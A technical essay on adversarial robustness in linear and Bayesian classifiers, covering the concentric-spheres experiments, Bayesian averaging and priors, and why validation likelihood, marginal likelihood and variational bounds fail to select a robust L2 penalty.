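These figures are for a classifier with the best possible threshold. Bekasov and Murray's formula has no bias term, so with positive weights every score would be positive if the features were not centred. The normalisation must therefore also have subtracted each feature's mean, which puts the threshold at about 1.345 times the average weight. Every weight then has to lie between 0.80 and 1.345 times the average weight, which raises the number of points required to about 5,300 with normalisation and 7,200 without it.

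At 1,000 points, then, even an extremely strong penalty would probably leave errors on the spheres. Bekasov and Murray's conclusion still holds for such penalties, although their explanation does not. The estimate is inconclusive for intermediate penalties, which only a sweep could test.

The finding that more data solves the problem also makes sense when the penalty is very weak. The spherical boundary gives every training point in a class the same score, so all the points can lie equally far from it. Once there are enough training points in all directions, the sphere is the widest-margin classifier. The problem is therefore too little data on 500 separate coordinates, not the size of the classifier's weights.

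### Errors far from ordinary inputs

Under the usual definition of adversarial error, the same strongly penalised classifier does well. It misclassifies some points on the spheres, but they are extremely rare. In the estimate for 1,000 unnormalised points, the score of a random input lies more than ten standard deviations from the threshold, so a validation set of any practical size would contain no errors.

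The errors are also far from typical inputs. A typical point on the outer sphere would have to move at least 0.47 to reach a misclassified point on the same sphere, and a typical inner point at least 0.53. Both distances exceed the 0.3 gap between the spheres. An attacker free to leave the sphere can reach the boundary by moving an outer point about 0.14 towards the centre, but the same is true of the perfect classifier. The two classifiers are almost equally robust against small L2 perturbations.

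Whether a strong penalty cures this problem therefore depends on what counts as a cure. It would probably leave no extra vulnerability to small perturbations of typical inputs, but it would not remove every error from the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' first network was worse by both standards, and the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from an input.

Bekasov and Murray's measure also mixes errors with confidence. A very strong penalty brings every probability close to 0.5, so the highest wrong-class probability would fall from 0.999 to just above 0.5 even if the boundary did not move. Confidence on ordinary inputs would fall too.

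### Averaging over many classifiers

Bekasov and Murray also tested full Bayesian prediction, which averages over plausible weight vectors instead of using only the most probable one. They compared several ways of approximating that average:

- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many weight vectors from the posterior, the distribution of weights given the data.
- The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights, using the curvature of the posterior there.
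- Variational inference chooses the normal distribution that best matches the posterior overall.
- Bootstrapping retrains the classifier on random resamples of the training data.

Each average is over 1,000 samples or models. The table's last column gives the wrong-class probability when a new set of samples or models classifies the adversarial points found for the original set.

| Method | Average confidence on validation points | Adversarial error | Error with new samples |
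|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable weights (MAP) | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Variational, with a learned prior width | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, with a learned prior mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

MCMC reduced the adversarial error from 0.999 to 0.558, and its predictions on ordinary inputs remained confident. The Laplace approximation reached 0.499, but only because its predictions were uncertain on all inputs. Many steep boundaries fit the separable data equally well, so the posterior is flat near its peak and the fitted normal distribution is far too wide. Bootstrapping hardly helped because its models shared weaknesses. Points that were adversarial for one ensemble were also adversarial for another.

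Averaging produces uncertainty because the plausible weight vectors give different predictions where the training data barely constrain them. The worst points for a single linear classifier lie on the coordinate axes, where one squared coordinate is 1 or 1.69 and the others are zero. In a training set of 1,000 points, hardly any squared coordinate would exceed 0.1. One plausible classifier may overweight the 17th coordinate and misclassify the inner point on that axis, while another underweights it and classifies the point correctly. If 56% of the sampled classifiers give the wrong class a probability of 1 and the other 44% give it 0, the average is 0.56.

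A user can treat this doubt as a warning, but it does not supply the correct label. The MCMC average still gives the wrong class the higher probability at its worst point. This is partly because the sample is finite, since new samples gave the same points a wrong-class probability of only 0.205. An attacker who knows the particular 1,000 weight vectors can exploit their chance imbalances. The search may also miss an ensemble's worst point, so the true adversarial errors could be higher than those in the table.

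### A prior with the right centre

The last row of the table uses extra knowledge. Bekasov and Murray knew that the ideal weights are nearly equal, so they gave all the weights a common unknown mean:

wᵢ ~ N(μ, σ_w²), with μ ~ N(0, σ_μ²)

The data determine μ. An ordinary L2 penalty corresponds to fixing μ at zero, and the new prior replaces it with

λ Σ (wᵢ − μ)²

This prior penalises differences between the weights but barely constrains their common size. All 500 coordinates contribute to the estimate of μ, so 1,000 points provide much more information about μ than about any single weight. With this prior, the search found no point at which the average favoured the wrong class, and mean confidence on validation points rose to 1.000.

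The formula also suggests that an L2 penalty could work on this problem without averaging if it pulled the weights towards each other instead of towards zero. If this penalty is very strong, the weights become equal and the boundary approaches a sphere, even with 1,000 training points. Normalising the features would make the weights slightly unequal in the original units, but their estimated ratio of about 1.5 is still within the limit of 1.69.

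*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it is uncertain about inputs far from its training data and its predictions are unaffected by any transformation that leaves the true class unchanged. On the spheres, every rotation leaves the class unchanged. A model with that symmetry built in needs only one training point from each sphere, because every other point is a rotation of one of those two. A model with the uncertainty but not the symmetry rejects unfamiliar inputs, including valid ones that it should classify.

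Bekasov and Murray's shared mean captures part of the symmetry because it treats the coordinates alike. Such knowledge is much harder to get for photographs or malware, where nobody can list every change that preserves the class.

A badly chosen prior can make a classifier more vulnerable. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) develops priors that heavily shrink many of a network's weights, so that engineers can prune it without losing accuracy. On the spheres, a zero weight guarantees errors, because the classifier ignores movement along that axis. Validation would not reveal these errors. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

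There are also theoretical reasons to learn the prior's width from the data. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, when estimating a set of means from noisy measurements, a Gaussian weight prior of fixed width does not give the smallest possible worst-case error, but a suitable heavy-tailed distribution over the output variance does. The worst case is over the unknown means, and the noise is random, so the result supports flexible priors but does not concern attacks on inputs. In Bekasov and Murray's experiments, learning the width did not reduce adversarial error with variational inference, but learning the mean did with MCMC.

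### Narrower priors in neural networks

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, ran the kind of sweep that Bekasov and Murray's paper lacks, though on neural networks. They used variational inference to train small Bayesian networks with three hidden layers on 5,000 images, tried four prior variances, and attacked the networks with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The datasets were MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

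| Prior variance | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy, attacked | MNIST loss, attacked | FashionMNIST accuracy, clean | FashionMNIST accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 20.5% | 18.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 30.9% | 6.6 | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 23.6% | 3.6 | 83.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.3 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Narrowing the prior made the networks' outputs change more slowly as the input changed. On MNIST it also steadily lowered the loss under attack, but accuracy under attack peaked at a prior variance of 1. On FashionMNIST, accuracy under attack never rose above 8.8%. At a variance of 0.01, the networks assigned every image to the same class and were right about a tenth of the time.

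Blaas and Roberts considered whether a narrow prior also shrinks the gap between the scores of the top two classes, which would offset the benefit of slower change. They doubted it because the loss under attack mostly fell along with the prior variance. That is not strong evidence, because shrinking all the outputs lowers the loss on a confidently misclassified image even if the image stays misclassified, as in the linear case.

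### Bayesian averaging under stronger attacks

MCMC's uncertainty on the spheres may not mean that Bayesian networks are naturally robust. Several papers claimed that they are, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the published code and found errors in the evaluations. One error was averaging the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of their average prediction. Combined with numerical overflow, this gave many inputs a gradient of zero, so the attack left them unchanged. After correction, the reported accuracy on attacked MNIST images fell from 97% to 2.2% for networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate method available.

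Their own tests gave similar results. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, a convolutional network with HMC was 99.3% accurate on clean digits and 0.6% accurate under attack. An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.3% and 1.1%, so averaging over HMC samples made no useful difference to the predicted labels.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty could help detect attacks. They mixed clean and attacked images, had the model reject the ones it was least sure of, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over many rejection rates. Random rejection would score about 50% and perfect detection 87.5%. Against an attack aimed at both the label and the uncertainty, HMC scored 60% on MNIST, slightly better than random, but 41% on FashionMNIST, which is worse than random. The three approximations that need less computation scored below 30% on both. Feng and colleagues describe the spheres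 experiment as a simplified synthetic setting, and their image results give little reason to expect the same benefits outside it.

Bekasov and Murray avoided the zero-gradient problem. For a single classifier they maximised the score instead of the probability, and for ensembles they began with a more stable bound on the average. Their positive result for MCMC is therefore unlikely to come from that problem. A more likely reason for the contrast with images is that the sphere model had the right features and only 500 weights, so sampling could cover the plausible classifiers well.

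Linear models show most clearly why averaging alone is a limited defence. In Bayesian linear regression with a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the average of the plausible weight vectors is the ridge solution, so the mean prediction matches that of ridge regression and averaging adds only an estimate of uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked such models on three real datasets, trying to move each prediction to a target of twice the average outcome. On California house prices, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.2 reduced the typical gap between prediction and target from 2.27 to 0.36.

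Arce and colleagues also used adversarial perturbations to change a network's uncertainty. They trained a Bayesian network on MNIST digits, so it was normally much less certain about images of letters. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5 almost erased this difference. Raising the network's uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on letters.

### Putting the attacker into the model

Recent Bayesian defences keep the prior but change the model's assumptions about its inputs. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) use the worst-case squared error of adversarially trained linear regression, but obtain a distribution of weights instead of one solution. They found this distribution more robust than the ordinary posterior on real and synthetic data. Both distributions used the same kind of Gaussian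 prior, so the improvement came from modelling the attack.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, extend the idea to attackers whose methods are uncertain. They train the model as if each label came from an attacked version of the input, with the attack drawn from a distribution of possible attacks. On MNIST, a Bayesian network without this defence was 96% accurate on clean digits and 6% accurate under an attack with an L2 budget of 2. Training against a mixture of attacks raised these accuracies to 97% and 70%.

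## Why validation likelihood cannot choose the penalty

An engineer cannot choose the strength λ of an L2 penalty by minimising the penalised training loss. For any given weights, that loss is lowest when λ is zero, so minimising it over λ would always remove the penalty (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024, *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*). Including the prior's normalising term, D·ln σ for D weights, does not help, because the objective then falls without limit as the weights and σ shrink to zero together.

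Engineers usually run a grid search over λ, or equivalently over the prior variance σ², and keep the value with the highest log-likelihood on separate validation data, which for logistic regression means the lowest validation loss. This is a sensible way to get good probabilities for ordinary inputs, but it can fail badly to produce a robust boundary. The likelihood mostly measures the size of the weights if the classifier separates the validation data easily, and although it is more useful if the classes overlap, this is only true for typical inputs.

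### Saturation

A validation example with score margin m has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.0067 at m = 5, 0.000045 at m = 10 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20. If every validation example lies on the correct side of the boundary, doubling w and b doubles every score margin and raises the likelihood without moving the boundary. A broader prior allows larger weights, so it tends to have a higher validation likelihood even when its boundary is no better.

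The advantage soon becomes negligible. Going from m = 10 to m = 20 lowers the loss by only 0.000045 per example. Rounding can then remove the difference. In single precision, the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 from about m = 17, so software that computes the formula directly returns a loss of zero. A more careful formula keeps the loss above zero until m is around 100, but differences that small are not useful for comparing the classifiers.

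Two classifiers can also tie on likelihood when one is much easier to fool, because likelihood depends only on score margins, not on distances to the boundary. Suppose validation examples lie at (1, 0.02) for class +1 and (−1, −0.02) for class −1. One classifier has weights (20, 0) and the other (0, 1000), both with no bias. Both give every example a score margin of 20, and so a loss of 2 × 10⁻⁹. An L2 attacker has to move an input by 1 to cross the first boundary but by only 0.02 to cross the second. If the weight of 1,000 rises to 1,050, the score margin becomes 21 and the second classifier has the higher likelihood, even though it is easier to fool.

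### Why the weights grow without limit

On separable training data, the unpenalised logistic loss has no minimum, so maximum-likelihood weights do not exist. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof for classifiers without a bias. Let v be any weight vector that labels every training example correctly, so that yᵢ(v·xᵢ) is positive for all i. The slope of the loss in the direction v is

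−Σ yᵢ(v·xᵢ) / (1 + e^(mᵢ))

where mᵢ is the current score margin of example i. Every term in the sum is positive, so the slope is negative at any finite w, and moving further along v always lowers the loss. Gradient descent with a small enough step size must still bring the gradient to zero eventually. It can do so only if every score margin grows to infinity.

Soudry and colleagues also proved that after t steps the weights are roughly ln t times a fixed vector in the direction of the widest-margin classifier. The smallest score margin on the training set therefore grows by about 2.3 each time the number of steps increases tenfold.

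An L2 penalty keeps the weights finite, but a weak one still lets them become very large. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that the length of w diverges as λ approaches zero when the loss is logistic. A simple case shows how fast. If n training examples all lie at distance γ from the boundary, the penalised fit has a score margin m that satisfies

m(1 + e^m) = nγ²σ²

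so m grows roughly as the logarithm of the prior variance. With 1,000 examples at a distance of 1, a prior variance of 1 gives m = 5.2 and a loss of 0.005 per example. A prior variance of 10,000 gives m = 13.5 and a loss of about 0.000001.

Some weights can diverge even when the data are not fully separable. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) showed that if part of the data is separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss still sends the weights to infinity in the widest-margin direction for that part. In a spam filter, for example, a rare word might appear in a few spam emails and in no legitimate ones. Raising its weight always lowers the training loss, so without a penalty the weight grows indefinitely, even if the other words leave many emails ambiguous.

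### A sweep in which the broadest prior always wins

The earlier example with ten points per class shows what saturation does to a grid search. Nine of the positive points lie at (4, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the negative points are their mirror images. Logistic regression on these points has a bias of zero, and its two weights solve separate equations:

36 / (1 + e^(4w₁)) = λw₁

1 / (1 + e^(w₂)) = λw₂

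Suppose the validation data contain the same mixture of points. The following table gives the average validation loss and the adversarial error at two L2 budgets.

| Prior variance σ² | λ | Validation loss | Margin of the nine | Margin of the tenth | Adversarial error at ε = 0.5 | Adversarial error at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.39 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 3.37 | 0.54 | 0% | 10% |
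| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0022 | 1.85 | 0.89 | 0% | 100% |
| 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00004 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 0% | 100% |
| 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000001 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

The validation loss falls from each row to the next, so choosing by validation loss always selects the broadest prior on the list. Engineers have little guidance on which priors to list. Harvey and colleagues note that for one method of fine-tuning networks, its creators recommended searching prior scales from 1 to 10¹⁰, while later work with the same prior and datasets searched from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

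Against an attacker with a budget of 2, the winning classifier gets every input wrong, while the one with a prior variance of 1 gets only 10% wrong. Against a budget of 0.5, the winning classifier makes no errors. The validation losses do not depend on the attacker's budget, so they lead to a good choice at the smaller budget only by luck. Validation accuracy is no better, because all five classifiers label every validation point correctly.

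This derivation probably applies to the concentric spheres too, since the classifier there made no validation errors. Bekasov and Murray fixed a broad prior instead of selecting one, but validation likelihood would probably have favoured even broader priors, though only slightly.

### What one misclassified example changes

Validation likelihood stops favouring ever larger weights once the validation data contain an error that larger weights cannot correct. Suppose that 999 validation examples lie at a distance of 1 on the correct side of a fixed boundary, and one lies at a distance of 0.1 on the wrong side. Increasing ‖w‖ reduces the loss on the 999 but increases it on the other one, and the total is lowest at ‖w‖ = 9.5. Without the misclassified example, the total would keep falling as ‖w‖ grew, even though the boundary and its robustness would be the same.

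Soudry and colleagues proved the corresponding result for training time t. If the widest-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows in proportion to ln t, even if the boundary is still improving. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Stopping at the lowest recorded validation loss would have kept the less accurate network.

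They recommend watching the validation error instead of the loss. That avoids the distortion from growing weights, but the error rate is a coarse measure. On 1,000 examples it changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and it often barely changes while the boundary rotates a long way, as it did in the sweeps on 3s and 7s.

### Confidence and direction when classes overlap

With overlapping classes, the validation loss usually has a minimum at a moderate λ. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains what this minimum represents by splitting the loss into two parts. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For example, 90% of the inputs given a probability of 0.9 should belong to the class. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities, so it measures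 how poorly the scores tell the classes apart.

For two normal classes with the same covariance and a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the midpoint between their means, refinement error depends only on the direction of w, and some rescaling of w reduces calibration error to zero. Since rescaling does not move the boundary, calibration error has no bearing on robustness, but it still affects which λ validation likelihood selects.

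Berta and colleagues showed that in penalised logistic regression with many features, calibration error and refinement error generally reach their minima at different values of λ. The λ with the lowest validation loss is then a compromise that minimises neither. Calibration error tends to reach its minimum at the stronger penalty when most features are about equally informative, and refinement error does when only a few are informative. The penalty chosen by validation loss can therefore be too strong or too weak to give the best boundary direction, depending on the data.

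They propose correcting each model's confidence before comparing values of λ. For each λ, the engineer uses temperature scaling, which multiplies all the scores by one constant chosen to minimise the validation loss, and then compares the resulting losses. In one simulation with 2,000 training examples and 1,000 features, choosing λ this way lowered the final loss by 2%. Their theory predicts reductions of up to 25% in other settings. They warn that the method can overfit a small validation set.

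However, temperature scaling makes saturation worse. If a classifier makes no validation errors, multiplying its logits by a large enough constant brings its validation loss as close to zero as desired. All such classifiers therefore get the same result, including the fragile and the robust one in the two-feature example. Even when the classes overlap, the method selects the direction that best separates typical inputs, which may not be the direction most robust to attack.

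In one example, two balanced normal classes have means (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). In both classes, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression gives the weights (2, 40). These produce the correct probability for every input, so no classifier has a higher expected likelihood on new data. As λ increases, w turns towards the line between the class means, and at some λ the two weights are equal.

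| L2 budget | Adversarial error, weights (2, 40) | Adversarial error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 22% |

The classifier with the best likelihood is safer than the classifier with equal weights at an attack budget of 0.1, but it fails three times as often at 0.3. Nothing has saturated, and the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. More validation data would only make the engineer more confident in choosing (2, 40). The best penalty depends on the attacker's budget, and the likelihood contains no information about that budget.

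### Error under attack on the validation set

The most direct alternative is to choose the λ with the lowest adversarial error on the validation data. For a linear classifier, the distance formula gives this error exactly, with little more computation than measuring accuracy. One pass through the data gives the error for every attack budget ε, because the adversarial error at ε is the share of examples whose margin, measured in the attacker's norm, is at most ε.

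The engineer must specify the norm and the budget. In the ten-point example, a budget of 2 rules out the three broadest priors, while a budget of 0.5 rules out only the narrowest and leaves the other four tied. Nearly every candidate has an error close to its clean error if the budget is too small, and fails completely if it is too large. Comparing the candidates over a range of plausible budgets avoids both problems. In this example, the comparison favours a prior variance of 1, which is at least as good as every other candidate at both budgets.

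An adversarial error of 20% measured on 1,000 validation examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, though comparisons between classifiers on the same examples are usually more precise. The formula can also overstate the error, because it leaves out limits on the inputs (a pixel cannot be darker than black, for example) and counts perturbations that change the true class as successful attacks.

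Replacing the error rate with the worst-case logistic loss from adversarial training would reintroduce saturation, because larger weights also lower this loss once every validation example lies further than ε from the boundary. However, it penalises large weights for every example within ε of the boundary, which the ordinary validation loss does not.

Researchers already commonly validate deep networks under attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), for instance, evaluates each network at the epoch where it performs best across the attack types known at that point. This approach can fail against an unknown type of attack, since the candidate that best withstands an L2 attacker may do poorly against an L∞ attacker.

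The best training settings can also depend on what the attacker knows. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied how the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size affect robustness to transfer and query attacks. A transfer attacker designs the attack on a substitute model, while a query attacker sends inputs to the real model and learns from its answers. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%, so a setting tuned against one attacker can be wrong for the other. They searched for settings that worked against both, and found the best compromises in distributed training. The distance formula avoids this choice by assuming the worst case, in which the attacker knows the weights, but it may lead to more caution than a particular deployment needs.

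### A low quantile of the margins

An engineer who cannot name a budget can instead fix an acceptable failure rate, such as 5%, and choose the λ that maximises the 5% quantile of the validation margins. All but 5% of the validation examples have margins above this quantile, so the chosen classifier withstands the largest budget before its adversarial error passes 5%. Because the margins are distances, rescaling w does not change them, and the criterion does not saturate.

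The result depends on the quantile, much as the adversarial error depends on the budget. In the ten-point example, the tenth point is 10% of the data, so the 5% quantile is that point's margin, which is largest for the broadest prior. The 20% quantile is the margin of the other nine, which is largest for the narrowest prior. An engineer who changes the acceptable failure rate from 5% to 20% would therefore switch from the broadest prior in the grid to the narrowest.

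The smallest margin in the validation set is a poor criterion because it depends on a single example, which may be mislabelled. The average margin is also a poor criterion. For balanced classes it is largest in the nearest-centroid direction, so using it to choose λ would nearly always select the strongest penalty on the list, regardless of accuracy. A quantile of the margins is useful only if the clean error is below the chosen rate. If a classifier gets 10% of the examples wrong, its 5% quantile is negative and measures how far some of the misclassified examples lie on the wrong side.

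### Marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians often choose a prior without any validation data. They use the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

p(y | X, σ²) = ∫ p(y | X, w) p(w | σ²) dw

A very broad prior spreads its probability over many weights that fit the data badly, which lowers the average likelihood. This penalises needless flexibility, so it should guard against overfitting.

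The evidence can saturate too. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, examined it for Gaussian process classifiers, which place a prior directly on the score at each input. A very small prior scale gives every label a probability of one half, so the evidence for n labels is 2⁻ⁿ. A very large scale turns the smooth probability curve into a step. The evidence is then the prior probability of classifying every training example correctly, and increasing the scale further does not change it.

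The same reasoning applies to a linear classifier with a Gaussian prior on its weights. For the ten-point example without a bias, the evidence is about 0.00003 at a prior variance of 0.01, 0.06 at 1, 0.21 at 100, 0.246 at 10⁴ and 0.250 at 10⁸. It approaches a quarter as the variance grows because a classifier labels all 20 points correctly when both weights are positive, which is true of a quarter of all directions. The evidence is also highest for the broadest prior, which fails on every input at a budget of 2, and is almost the same for the two broadest priors.

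On real data with some ambiguity, the evidence can work well for choosing prior settings for ordinary predictions. In *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) trained non-linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, with 767 images for training and 773 for testing. They computed the evidence for a grid of prior settings and compared it with how much information the predictions gave about the test labels. Settings that were good by one measure were generally good by the other, but Kuss and Rasmussen did not test attacks.

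The evidence is also hard to compute. Sampling gives accurate estimates, but Kuss and Rasmussen sometimes needed several hours to compute one for a few hundred examples. Faster approximations can shift the optimum. Other researchers had maximised a lower bound on the evidence instead, but the bound peaked at settings that gave worse test predictions than those chosen by a more accurate approximation.

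### Learned prior variances

Large models need a cheaper method still, and the usual choice is the variational bound. The engineer approximates the posterior by a simple distribution q and maximises

(expected log-likelihood under q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

where the KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior. The result is never greater than the log evidence. Training can adjust the prior variance along with q, so one run replaces the whole grid search.

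Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, found that this can underfit badly when a model has many more weights than training examples. They adapted a network with millions of weights to CIFAR-10 using 1,000 images. The standard bound strongly favoured a version with 28.6% test accuracy over one with 87.3%. The KL divergence in the bound sums over every weight, so it outweighs the likelihood term from the images.

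They proposed multiplying the expected log-likelihood by D/N, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 10 million weights and 1,000 images, each image then counts 10,000 times. The modified bound favoured the more accurate version, and the method matched the accuracy of a grid search in under 3 hours, while the grid search took more than 88. The multiplier is a practical correction, however, because it treats the data as if the engineer had seen many identical copies. Their results concern accuracy on ordinary images.

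The formula for the learned variance gives a reason not to expect robustness from it automatically. Suppose that q is a normal distribution with mean w̄ and variance s² for each of the D weights, and that the prior has mean zero. The update that Harvey and colleagues derived in 2024 then becomes

σ² = s² + ‖w̄‖²/D

Substituting this into the KL divergence leaves

(D/2)·ln(1 + ‖w̄‖²/(D s²))

Multiplying w̄ and s by the same number does not change this expression. A fixed prior variance penalises long weight vectors, but a learned variance grows with them and removes that penalty, so the expression only penalises weights that are large relative to their uncertainty. Only the data term then limits the overall scale, because some weight vectors drawn from q misclassify training examples, and larger weights increase the loss on those errors. Neither term involves the distance from an input to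 the boundary. This fits the result on the concentric spheres, where learning the prior width by variational inference did not reduce the adversarial error.
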